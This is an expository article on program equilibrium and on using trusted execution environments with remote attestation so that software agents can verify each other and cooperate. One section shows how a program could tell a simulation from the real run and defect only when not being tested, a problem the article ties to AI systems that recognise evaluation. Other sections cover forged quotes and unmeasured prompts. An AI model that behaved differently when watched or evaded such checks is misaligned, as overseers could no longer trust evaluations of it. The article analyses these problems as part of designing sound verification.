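# Trusted execution environments as a practical route to program equilibrium between agents

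## Background on program equilibrium and remote attestation

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory for games in which each player acts through a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. Cooperation can then be stable even where the standard theory predicts that both sides will cheat. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that runs code isolated from the machine's owner and operating system, and lets a remote party check which code is running. Combining the two might allow software agents with different owners, on different machines, to cooperate even if neither owner trusts the other.

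Take two such agents, A and B, who will deal with each other only once. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the case of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space for public use. Opening it is cooperation and keeping it closed is defection. Each does best by using the other's space while keeping its own closed. The payoffs, with A's first, might be these:

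| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Promising to cooperate beforehand makes no difference, because the promise does not change the payoffs. Repeated play can help if the players do not know which round will be the last, since a player can then punish a defection in a later round, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

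### The program game

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) imagined a tournament between programs, each of which receives its opponent's full text as data. He took the idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (integers that encode a program's complete text) written on their foreheads. A program could simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. Simulation also seems pointless, since defecting is best whatever the opponent does.

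Howard's answer was a program called MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent is identical to itself and defects otherwise. He put five copies of MIRROR in a tournament with five unconditional defectors, with each player meeting every other once. On his payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0), each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 13. On the payoffs in the table above, each defector still scores 9, but each MIRROR scores 17.

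As his paper went to press, Howard found that Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein extended the result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1998, and Tennenholtz named the concept. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the idea and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

The formal version adds a second game on top of the first. Start with an ordinary two-player game in which u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs. In the program game built on it, player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂. Each program receives the other as input and outputs a move, so that p₁(p₂) is the move player 1's program makes against player 2's. Player 1's payoff is then

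U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

and player 2's payoff has the same form. A pair (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every program p₁ that player 1 could have submitted, and likewise for player 2. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The definition makes sense only if every program stops and outputs a move. Tennenholtz guaranteed this by using a programming language without loops. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, instead require that every program in the permitted set halt against every other. They also prove that any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, because a program may ignore its input and always make the same move. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, even though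 readable code makes cooperation possible.

### CliqueBot

Howard's MIRROR now usually goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program == this_program:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A switches to any other program, B's CliqueBot detects that the texts differ and defects. A then gets 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting, or an expected payoff between the two by randomising. A can therefore get at most 1 by switching, which is less than 3. The same is true for B, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

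A can no longer get the payoff of 5. To get it, A would have to defect while B cooperates, but B cooperates only with a copy of CliqueBot, and a copy of CliqueBot does not defect against B. The earlier argument for defection assumed that B's move would stay fixed when A changed its own, but here changing A's program also changes B's move.

A program that compares its opponent with "this_program" needs access to its own text, but it cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy and the instructions around it would together be longer than the copy. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that its opponent's first part matches the quoted text, and that the rest of the opponent is the same text in quotation marks. He printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.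 Tennenholtz avoided the problem by having the computer that runs both programs supply them as files, so the test is an ordinary file comparison.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with programs whose source code is "byte-for-byte identical" to its own (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Howard already saw that adding a few spaces to a line would produce a second type of MIRROR, which cooperates with its own kind and defects against the original, "although the differences between types are minute". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) reports that earlier researchers criticized the criterion as too fragile for practical use. Much of the later theory concerns programs that tolerate differences, such as FairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Howard suggested a modest remedy, in which the program compares only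 the subroutine that each side uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is one of many outcomes that programs can sustain in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least its minimax value.

A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies yields it, where a strategy may be a fixed move or a lottery over moves. A player's minimax value, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point, is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when it responds as well as it can. For player i,

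vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of uᵢ).

In the game above, if B cooperates with probability q, A's best response is to defect, which earns 1 + 4q on average. B minimizes this payoff by never cooperating, so A's minimax value is 1, as is B's.

The proof generalises CliqueBot. The players settle on a target outcome and submit the same program text, which contains each player's part in that outcome and the strategy that would hold each player to its minimax value. Each copy plays its part in the target outcome if it faces identical text, and otherwise plays the punishing strategy. A deviator therefore gets at most its minimax value, which is no more than it would get from the target outcome, so deviating gains nothing.

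Economists call the result a folk theorem because it resembles older theorems about repeated games, in which the threat of punishment in later rounds supports a similar range of outcomes. Programs that read each other need only one round, because the punishing program can detect a deviation in the other's code before choosing its own move and punish it in the same round.

The theorem also allows very unequal equilibria. Suppose the common text has A always cooperate and B cooperate half the time. A then averages 1.5 and B averages 4. Both payoffs exceed 1, so this is an equilibrium. It remains one even if B cooperates only a third of the time, which gives A exactly 1 and B about 4.33. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach, or how they come to agree on a text.

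Tennenholtz also notes in a footnote that each program randomises separately, so the theorem does not cover outcomes that need a shared coin. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because separate lotteries can produce every average payoff that a shared coin could. It does matter in coordination games, such as one where two players get (2, 1) by meeting at one place, (1, 2) by meeting at another and nothing by missing each other. A shared coin gives each player 1.5 on average, which separate coins cannot do because the players will sometimes miss each other.

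### Who runs the programs?

Tennenholtz assumes that both programs run on a shared computer. This guarantees that what a program reads about its opponent is accurate, because the computer executes the same files that it compares. He remarks that one may view the computer as a mediator.

Agents with different owners usually have no such machine. A's owner can send B an exact listing of CliqueBot and then run a program that always defects. B would read the listing, find it identical to its own text, cooperate and get 0. Or A's owner could run the real CliqueBot while B is checking and swap it for another program before the move. B needs evidence of which program is running on hardware that B does not control.

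Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption for a related reason. In practice, players have only partial access to one another, as when an outsider can send queries to a deployed AI model but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In their framework, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which may be exact, vague or empty. Exact beliefs give the program game. When beliefs are empty, each player is in effect choosing a move in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting.

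### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, the operator, meaning whoever controls the machine, can read a program's memory, alter its code while it runs, or feed it false data. In a TEE, the processor sets aside protected memory for one program instance, called an enclave, and blocks the operating system and other software from reading or changing that memory. The operator can still start the enclave, stop it, or cut it off from the network.

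Remote attestation lets the hardware prove to a distant party that an enclave is running particular code. Without it, isolation would be of little use to B, who is somewhere else and could not tell an enclave from an ordinary program presented as one. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes remote attestation as the defining capability of a TEE and stresses that software cannot forge the proof.

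Pass, Shi and Tramèr found in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that otherwise very different processor designs have converged on the same basic operation. The processor receives a program and inputs, runs the program inside an enclave, and uses a secret key to sign the program and its output together. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this program, running on such a processor, produced this output.

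In practice the processor signs a cryptographic hash of the code and initial data loaded into the enclave, called a measurement, rather than the whole program. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 or 48 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, a change to a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties who compile the same source code in exactly the same way can independently compute the measurement. The hash does not reveal the code, so a party who sees an unfamiliar measurement learns only that the program is not one it knows.

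The signed statement that carries the measurement is called a quote. B uses a chain of signatures to check that the quote was signed by a genuine processor and not with a key that A's owner made up. The hardware maker puts a secret into each chip during manufacture, and the keys that sign quotes depend on that secret. The maker vouches for these keys with certificates, which it signs with keys of its own. Those keys lead back to a single root key, whose public half the maker publishes. B starts from the public root key, checks each certificate in turn, and ends at the signature on the quote. The quote also includes version numbers for the chip's security firmware, so B can refuse a machine with known flaws. B has to trust the hardware maker, but it doesn't have to trust A's owner to report the code honestly.

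Besides the measurement, a quote has a small data field, 64 bytes long in Intel's and AMD's products, which the enclave can fill with any data. B can use this field to check that A's quote was made after B asked for it. B first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and A's enclave has to put the nonce in the field. Without this check, A's owner could save a quote from last month and send it again today.

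The field also lets B check that it is communicating with the enclave that produced the quote. A's enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, keeps the private key inside, and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into the field. Only the enclave can read messages that B encrypts with that public key, and any message signed with the private key must have come from the enclave. If the quote carried no key, A's owner could get a quote from an honest enclave and then use a different program to communicate with B.

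All of this depends on the isolation holding. Pass and colleagues note that Intel's SGX protects against attackers who tap the memory, but not against those who measure timing or power consumption. They also avoid claiming that any existing processor provably meets their formal model.

### What the main products measure

The main products differ in how much software goes into one enclave, and so in what a matching measurement establishes.

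| Product | What it isolates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a single application | The code and data loaded when the enclave starts, with their layout and access permissions |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The initial memory contents, usually the firmware; separate registers record the operating system and later software as they load |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The initial memory contents and processor state, usually the firmware, to which the host can add hashes of the operating system kernel |
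| Confidential GPUs (Nvidia's H100 and successors) | A graphics processor attached to a confidential virtual machine | The GPU's firmware and configuration |

SGX comes closest to the theory, since its measurement can identify one small program. An agent built on a large language model is more likely to need a whole virtual machine and a GPU. The virtual machine's launch measurement may identify only the firmware that starts the machine. B then has to work from the firmware to the operating system, and from there to the agent's program and the model's weights. The GPU's own quote shows that the device is genuine and in its protected mode, but it does not identify the model running on it.

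### The proposal

The proposal changes the program game so that each program checks a quote for the other's code instead of reading its source code. A and B each run their agent in an enclave on their own machine. Each enclave sends the other a quote and checks the one it receives before it moves, a procedure called mutual attestation. An agent cooperates if the measurement in the other's quote is on its allowlist and defects otherwise. If A's owner substitutes a program that is not on B's allowlist, B defects and the owner gets at most 1, just as with CliqueBot.

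*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists hardware, along with reputation, delegation and contracts, among the devices that could make an agent's commitments credible. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites 2024 work on letting agents from different organisations verify each other's TEEs without exposing sensitive operational data.

Evidence on whether the substitution works comes from game-theoretic and cryptographic proofs, protocol designs and prototypes, experiments with language-model agents, and systems in use on public blockchains. The proofs are exact but hold only for the idealised programs and hardware they assume. The blockchain systems face real attackers with money at stake, but their builders were mostly trying to solve problems other than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

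## How far attestation meets the assumptions of program equilibrium

Tennenholtz's shared computer gives each program the other's text, runs that same text, and turns each output into a move. The programmers can take no other action, and because his language has no loops, every program is guaranteed to produce an output. Two enclaves on two machines need the same guarantees, but an attestation quote provides only some of them. The theory also assumes that both players choose their programs at the same time, whereas real owners can try to commit first.

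### The program that runs

The assumption that attestation meets best is that the program B checks is the one A runs. The quote identifies the program. The enclave's key pair, which *AQUAREUM* (2020) also describes for Intel SGX, ties later messages to that program, so A's owner cannot swap programs unnoticed between B's check and the move.

Attestation covers only what the processor measured, and anything the enclave loads later may be missing from that measurement. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the remote machine started in an approved state, and the strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, the hardware vendor, and how current the list of approved values is.

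Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the programs in a program game could be prompts, which people write and language models interpret. The prompt is then the player's program, and the model is only the interpreter. If an enclave measures the model but receives its prompt after launch, the measurement is the same whether the prompt is "cooperate with copies of yourself" or "always defect".

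Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that makes any move it likes and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. A quote that leaves out the prompt allows such deviations, so it supports no cooperation. The enclave can fix this by hashing the prompt and putting the hash in the quote's data field, or by refusing any prompt that was not in memory at launch.

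### A hash in place of source code

B's program can search A's source code, run it, or try to prove something about it if the code is available. If B's program has only a measurement of the code, it can check whether the measurement matches one it already has, but it cannot tell a harmless variant of CliqueBot from a program that always defects.

Testing whether two programs are equal is enough for CliqueBot and for the proof of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Programs that compare measurements can therefore sustain the same range of payoffs as in the theorem, provided the other assumptions hold. They don't need Howard's trick with quotation marks, because an enclave can get its own measurement from the processor.

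The fragility remains, in a slightly different form. An extra space in the source is usually harmless because it disappears during compilation, but the same source can give a different measurement under another version of the compiler. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) considered making CliqueBot less fragile by giving it a list of acceptable programs. They found this brittle and opaque, because someone has to work out in advance, outside the program, which other programs will cooperate back. An allowlist of measurements has the same drawback.

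*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", and that a measurement identifies good code only if it ties back to source that someone has audited and built reproducibly. If A's owner publishes such source, B can compile it, compare the result with A's attestation quote, and then read the source knowing that it is what A runs. This gives B the readability that the theory assumes. An owner who wants to keep the code secret has to convince B of its properties in some other way.

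### When an output is a move

In the program game, a program's output is by definition a move, whereas an enclave outputs a string of bytes that has to pass through the operator's machine. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) notes that an SGX enclave cannot execute privileged instructions, so it must rely on an untrusted operating system for system calls. The operator can drop any message entering or leaving the enclave.

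In Tennenholtz's disk-space example, an accurate quote from A's enclave does not guarantee that A's disk is opened. The enclave can pass every check and output "open the disk" while A's owner, who controls the disk, leaves it closed. If B has opened its own disk, A's owner gets 5 and B gets 0.

The output is binding only if the enclave has sole control of whatever makes the move. Suppose cooperating means making a payment, and A's enclave generated the private key to the account and never released it. Then only the enclave can sign a payment, so A's owner cannot send the money elsewhere. If the owner had a copy of the key, they could empty the account first. Sole control is possible when the move is a signature or the release of a secret. It is much harder to arrange for a disk, a delivery of goods, or a bank account whose password the owner knows.

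*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* suggests connecting enclaves to a distributed ledger, so that each action by an agent can carry a hardware signature showing which attested code authorised it. The signature restrains the owner only if the ledger or the counterparty rejects actions that lack it.

Even if only the enclave controls the key, the operator can still switch the enclave off. The result then depends on how the rules treat silence. If silence counts as defection, A's owner can wait for B's payment to arrive, cut the power before A's own payment leaves, and collect 5. Silence counts as cooperation if both sums are already in escrow and each goes to the other side unless the payer's enclave signs a defection before a deadline. An owner who blocks its enclave's output can then only turn a defection into cooperation, which lowers its own payoff whatever the other side does.

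The escrow has to be out of both owners' reach, for example on a blockchain. Even then, it doesn't stop the owners from interfering with what their enclaves receive. B's owner could withhold A's quote from B's enclave, which would then find no match and defect, while A's enclave, having already seen a valid quote from B, cooperates. Cryptographers study this problem as fair exchange.

### Moves outside the program

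In the program game, a player's only action is to submit a program. An attestation quote shows that a particular enclave exists, but not that its owner is doing nothing else. Suppose two firms pool their customer data through attested agents that will refuse to sell it. One firm's agent refuses every buyer, but the firm itself sells a copy it kept from before the data was pooled.

Player 1's payoff was u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). With outside actions x₁ and x₂ it becomes

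u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁), x₁, x₂).

Neither program observes the owners' outside actions, x₁ and x₂, so neither can punish a bad choice. Each owner therefore picks the outside action with the highest payoff, as in a game without programs. For example, an owner could run several copies of the enclave and keep the most favourable result, or pay the other owner's staff.

Attestation does not directly prevent owners from acting outside the enclave. Some resources help because only one party can use them at a time, such as funds on a ledger whose only key is inside the enclave. Data can also help if the owner has only ever had it in a form that the enclave alone can decrypt. To restrict other outside actions, the owners need contracts, audits or reputation, which might have supported cooperation without the enclaves.

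### Programs that never answer

Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and some of their results exclude programs that deliberately loop forever after detecting a wrong move. A measurement does not show that a program halts. B also cannot tell an enclave stuck in a loop from one its operator has switched off, because neither responds.

Each program therefore needs a limit on its own computation, a deadline for the other side's reply, and a move to make when it reaches either one. An enclave can enforce the computation limit by counting its own steps, but the deadline requires a trusted clock, one that the operator cannot falsify. An operator who can speed up the clock can make the enclave stop waiting for an honest partner too early.

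A program's fallback move determines whether a defector can exploit it when it is short of computing power. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters per proof, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, since no proof that short exists, and gets a payoff of 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A program that falls back on defection instead misses some chances to cooperate but avoids being exploited.

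### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues defined it using Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about what a program outputs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

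Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem states that if the axioms prove □X → X, then they also prove X, where □X means "there is a proof of X". Let X be "A's FairBot cooperates" and Y be "B's FairBot cooperates".

1. From the two programs' code, □Y → X and □X → Y.
2. Anyone who can prove "X and Y" can prove each part, so □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y).
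3. Together these give □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "X and Y".

Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a further proof, in a slightly stronger set of axioms, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

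An unlimited search for proofs may never end. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limited FairBot to k characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Two such programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first. The result depends on the programs searching for a proof of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when bounded FairBot meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates, whatever the limit.

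FairBot needs A's code to prove anything about A, so a measurement alone is not enough. If A's owner also provides the code, the quote shows that FairBot's proof is about the program A is running. But Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. For a language-model agent, proofs are more realistic for the small conventional program around the model than for the model itself.

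### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that has to be able to run the other program but doesn't have to understand it:

```
SimulationBot(other_program):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run other_program against this_program
        make the same move
```

The ε step keeps two copies of the program from simulating each other forever. Each run ends the chain of simulations with probability ε, so a chain lasts 1/ε runs on average, including the real one. If ε is 0.1, that is an average of ten runs, nine of them simulated. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

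How small must ε be? Suppose that B submits this program and A's owner submits any program that cooperates against it with probability q. B's program then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q. The two machines draw their random numbers separately, so A's expected payoff is

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

A's payoff equals 3 at q = 1. The payoff is concave in q because the coefficient of q² is negative, so full cooperation is best for A if the slope at q = 1 is not negative. That slope is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

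Checking only against programs that always defect would set the limit on ε too high. With ε = 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, which is less than 3. But a program that cooperates five times out of six gets about 3.02, so it gains by defecting occasionally.

Within the limit, a smaller ε reduces exposure to defectors but takes more computing time. Against a program that always defects, SimulationBot averages 1 − ε, where a plain defector would get 1. With ε at 1/3, it loses a third of a point but needs only three runs on average. With ε at 0.01, it loses only a hundredth of a point but needs a hundred runs on average, each of which may take a lot of computation if the program is a large model. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) suggested to Oesterheld that running this chain of simulations is wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, and proposed that a program could recognise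 a familiar opponent and draw the length of the chain at random, without running every step.

Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the proof-based and simulation-based approaches are compatible. In a simple case he described to Filan, one program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove against SimulationBot, which either cooperates or copies its opponent. Owners who share their code would therefore not have to agree on an approach beforehand.

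With three or more players the chain branches. If each program simulates two others and ε is below 1/2, there is a positive chance that the process never ends. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a common sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of simulation for everyone. Simulation can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax value. They also prove that simulation without a common sequence cannot sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Attestation could help provide the sequence, because enclaves that have checked one another's quotes could draw it over an encrypted channel, as long as no operator can restart the draw after seeing the result.

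### Telling a simulation from the real run

The limit of 1/3 assumes that A's program cooperates with the same probability q when B simulates it as when it plays. Cooper and colleagues build this into their model by giving a simulated program only program texts and random numbers, so it "cannot tell" that it is in a simulation.

A program on attested hardware may be able to tell whether it is being simulated. *AGAPECert* (2022) explains that SGX attestation can prove to an application that it is dealing with the correct software in an enclave and not with an attacker's simulator. A's program could use the same feature to check whether it is itself running in an enclave. It requests a quote from the processor, defects if it receives a quote containing its own measurement, and cooperates otherwise. A then always cooperates in B's simulation, so B always cooperates and A gets 5. If B's owner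 does the same, both players defect and get 1.

Duclaux and colleagues note in a footnote that black-box tests deter bad behaviour only if the player cannot distinguish the test inputs from the real ones. If it can, its deviations in the real interaction are undetectable, and the theorem about undetectable deviations applies. They connect this problem to AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

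B might respond by running A's program in a second enclave on B's own machine, where B would get a genuine quote with the right measurement. A's program can get around this too, by checking for the key to A's funds, which only the enclave in the real run holds. Giving that enclave control of the funds made its output binding, but it also lets the program recognise the real run.

One solution is to split the program in two. An outer part obtains quotes, holds the key and submits the move. An inner part chooses the move, and receives only the other side's inner part and some random numbers. B verifies the outer part by its measurement and simulates the inner part, which gets the same kinds of input in the simulation as in the real run. The inner part can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, but B still needs a copy it can run and a hash showing that A's outer part loaded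 the same one. This restores the result, but the owners have to agree on acceptable outer parts, much as the owners of two CliqueBots have to agree on a program text.

### Forged quotes

Researchers have broken real TEEs, and an attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can produce a valid quote for a program that is not running. To relax the earlier assumption that a valid quote is certain evidence, suppose that a fraction f of the matching quotes A receives are forged by defectors. If A runs CliqueBot, it gets 3 from each honest partner and 0 from each forger, or 3(1 − f) on average. If A openly runs a program that always defects, its partners also defect and it gets 1. CliqueBot is better when 3(1 − f) > 1, or f < 2/3.

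This suggests that cooperation could survive very poor hardware, but the calculation treats f as a fixed rate of chance failures. Agents choose whether to forge, and against CliqueBot a successful forgery yields 5 while honesty yields 3. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and a failed attempt leads to mutual defection. The forger then averages 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s, which exceeds 3 when s is above 1/2. Two CliqueBots are therefore not in equilibrium if forging is free and works more than half the time, even if nobody has forged a quote yet and f is still zero.

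If forgeries always work, the forger gains 2 more per game than by playing honestly, so the cost of forging deters it only if it is at least 2 per game. An extracted key may work in many games before the hardware maker revokes it. If it works in 1,000 games, the attack is worth up to 2,000, so hardware that is safe enough for one small deal may not be safe enough for a large market. If both owners can forge freely and reliably, both can deviate undetected, and the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection.

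### What has to be added

The table sets out what attestation contributes to each assumption if the hardware is sound.

| Assumption | What attestation gives | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The program B checks is the one A runs | Evidence of the code and data that the processor measured | Hashes of any prompts, model weights or settings that the enclave loads later |
| Each program can read the other | A test of whether the other program matches a known measurement | Published source that anyone can rebuild exactly, or another way to establish what the code does |
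| The output is the move | A signature that ties a message to particular code | Sole control of the key or funds, and a rule for silence that neither owner can change |
| Players have no moves outside the program | Nothing directly | Resources that only the enclave can use, and contracts or audits for everything else |
| Every program answers | Nothing directly | Limits on computation, a trusted clock and a safe fallback move |
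| A program behaves the same in simulation as in the real run (needed for SimulationBot) | A way for the program to recognise the real run, which undermines the assumption | An attested outer part that keeps quotes and keys away from the part that chooses the move |

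## Who commits first, and what the first mover gains

In a program game, both players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can read the other's program and then rewrite their own. Enclave owners can launch at different times, so the later owner may already know which program theirs will face.

Each owner fixes a program and shows the other side a quote, and each enclave makes its move. These steps can happen in various orders. The order of moves determines who loses out if the other side stops halfway, which is the fair-exchange problem. The order of quotes depends on the messages in the handshake. Bargaining power depends on whether one owner's program is both fixed and visible before the other owner fixes theirs. If so, the first owner is a Stackelberg leader, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits first and a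 rival that responds. If A's owner fixes a program first but B's owner hasn't seen it when fixing their own, A gains no such lead.

### What a quote shows about timing

Suppose A's owner shows B a quote at 9:00, along with the source code of the program it attests to and a nonce for B's reply. B's owner reads the code, shuts down the enclave it had prepared, and instead launches a new program written as the best response to A's. At 9:10 it returns a quote that contains A's nonce and passes all of A's checks. The nonce shows that the quote was generated after A's request, but the quote contains no evidence that B chose its program before the request, which A would also need to know.

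Adding the launch time to the quote would not solve this, even with a trusted clock. B's owner could launch ten enclaves with ten different programs on Monday, wait to see A's program, and present whichever one does best against it.

An owner is committed to a program only if switching to another would leave the owner worse off. Suppose B's enclave holds the only key to the account for B's funds, and its program cannot pass the key on. An enclave relaunched with new code would not have the key, so once the money is in the account, B's owner cannot change programs without losing access to it.

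With some programs, an owner loses nothing by revealing the code first. Another owner who reads CliqueBot and knows their program will face it can do no better than run CliqueBot too. In other games, the order of commitment matters a great deal.

### Chicken

Chicken is a game in which each player can yield or insist, and the worst outcome for both is that both insist.

| | B yields | B insists |
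|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A insists, B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting. Suppose A's owner puts its stake under the sole control of an enclave and attests that the enclave runs a program that always insists. B's owner then does best to yield, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. If both owners commit this way before seeing each other's programs, both get 0. Neither can back out, because the arrangement that made their commitments credible prevents it.

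Choosing whether to commit blind or wait is itself a game of Chicken, with the same payoffs as the original. Let r be the probability that the other owner has committed blind to insisting. Otherwise the other owner waits and responds, and two owners who both wait settle on 3 each. Committing blind earns 5(1 − r) on average, and waiting earns r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r, so committing is better when r is below 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each owner commits with probability 2/3, so four times in nine they both insist and get 0. Each owner averages about 1.67.

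Committing first can also help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where committing to a fixed move gains nothing. Suppose A's owner attests a program that cooperates 35% of the time if B runs a particular program that always cooperates, and defects otherwise. B averages 1.05 by running that program and at most 1 by running anything else, so B runs it and A averages 4.3. The folk theorem allows such lopsided outcomes, but here the order of commitment selects one. The idea that a threat needs a conditional commitment is much older than program games. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling's writing in 1956.

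### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) proposed a general model of this kind of commitment. Players in the model use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold funds and that nobody can alter once deployed. Everyone can read the contracts, so one contract can depend on another.

The model represents a game as a tree. At each branching point, one player chooses a branch, and each end point lists the payoffs. Without contracts, the solution is the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's choice is the best one from that point onwards. Working backwards from the end points gives this equilibrium. An empty threat has no effect on it, because the player who made the threat would not carry it out.

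In the model, a contract removes some of its owner's branches from the game tree, which is called a cut. The contract must leave at least one way to finish the game, and it must remove the same branches at points its owner cannot tell apart. Deploying a contract is an extra move at the top of the tree, with one branch for each possible cut.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give an example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* Player 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1 would never carry out the threat. With a contract, player 1 can remove its own peaceful option if player 2 keeps the coin. Keeping the coin would then lead to annihilation, so player 2 hands it over.

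Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that giving one player a contract produces the Stackelberg equilibrium with that player as leader. With two contracts, the leader's cut can depend on the follower's cut, which gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader announces how it will respond to each commitment the follower might make, and can punish the ones it doesn't want. The 35% program above works this way, although their model leaves out lotteries. They also note that having the first contract is never a disadvantage, because its owner can deploy an empty one.

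Finding these equilibria can be very hard. For a game tree with m points, adding one contract can make the tree's size exponential in m, and each further contract adds another exponential. The paper gives a faster algorithm for games with two contracts and perfect information, where players see all earlier moves. It works up from the end points and records which outcomes the leader can bring about in each part of the tree. The leader can force the follower to accept an outcome if it can credibly threaten one that the follower likes less. At the top of the tree, the leader picks its favourite of the recorded outcomes. The running time is O(mℓ), so it grows at most in proportion to the number of points times the number of end points, ℓ.

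| Contracts | Information | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | O(mℓ), from earlier work |
| 1 | Imperfect | NP-complete |
| 2 | Perfect | O(mℓ) |
| 3 | Perfect | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| Any number | Perfect | PSPACE-hard |

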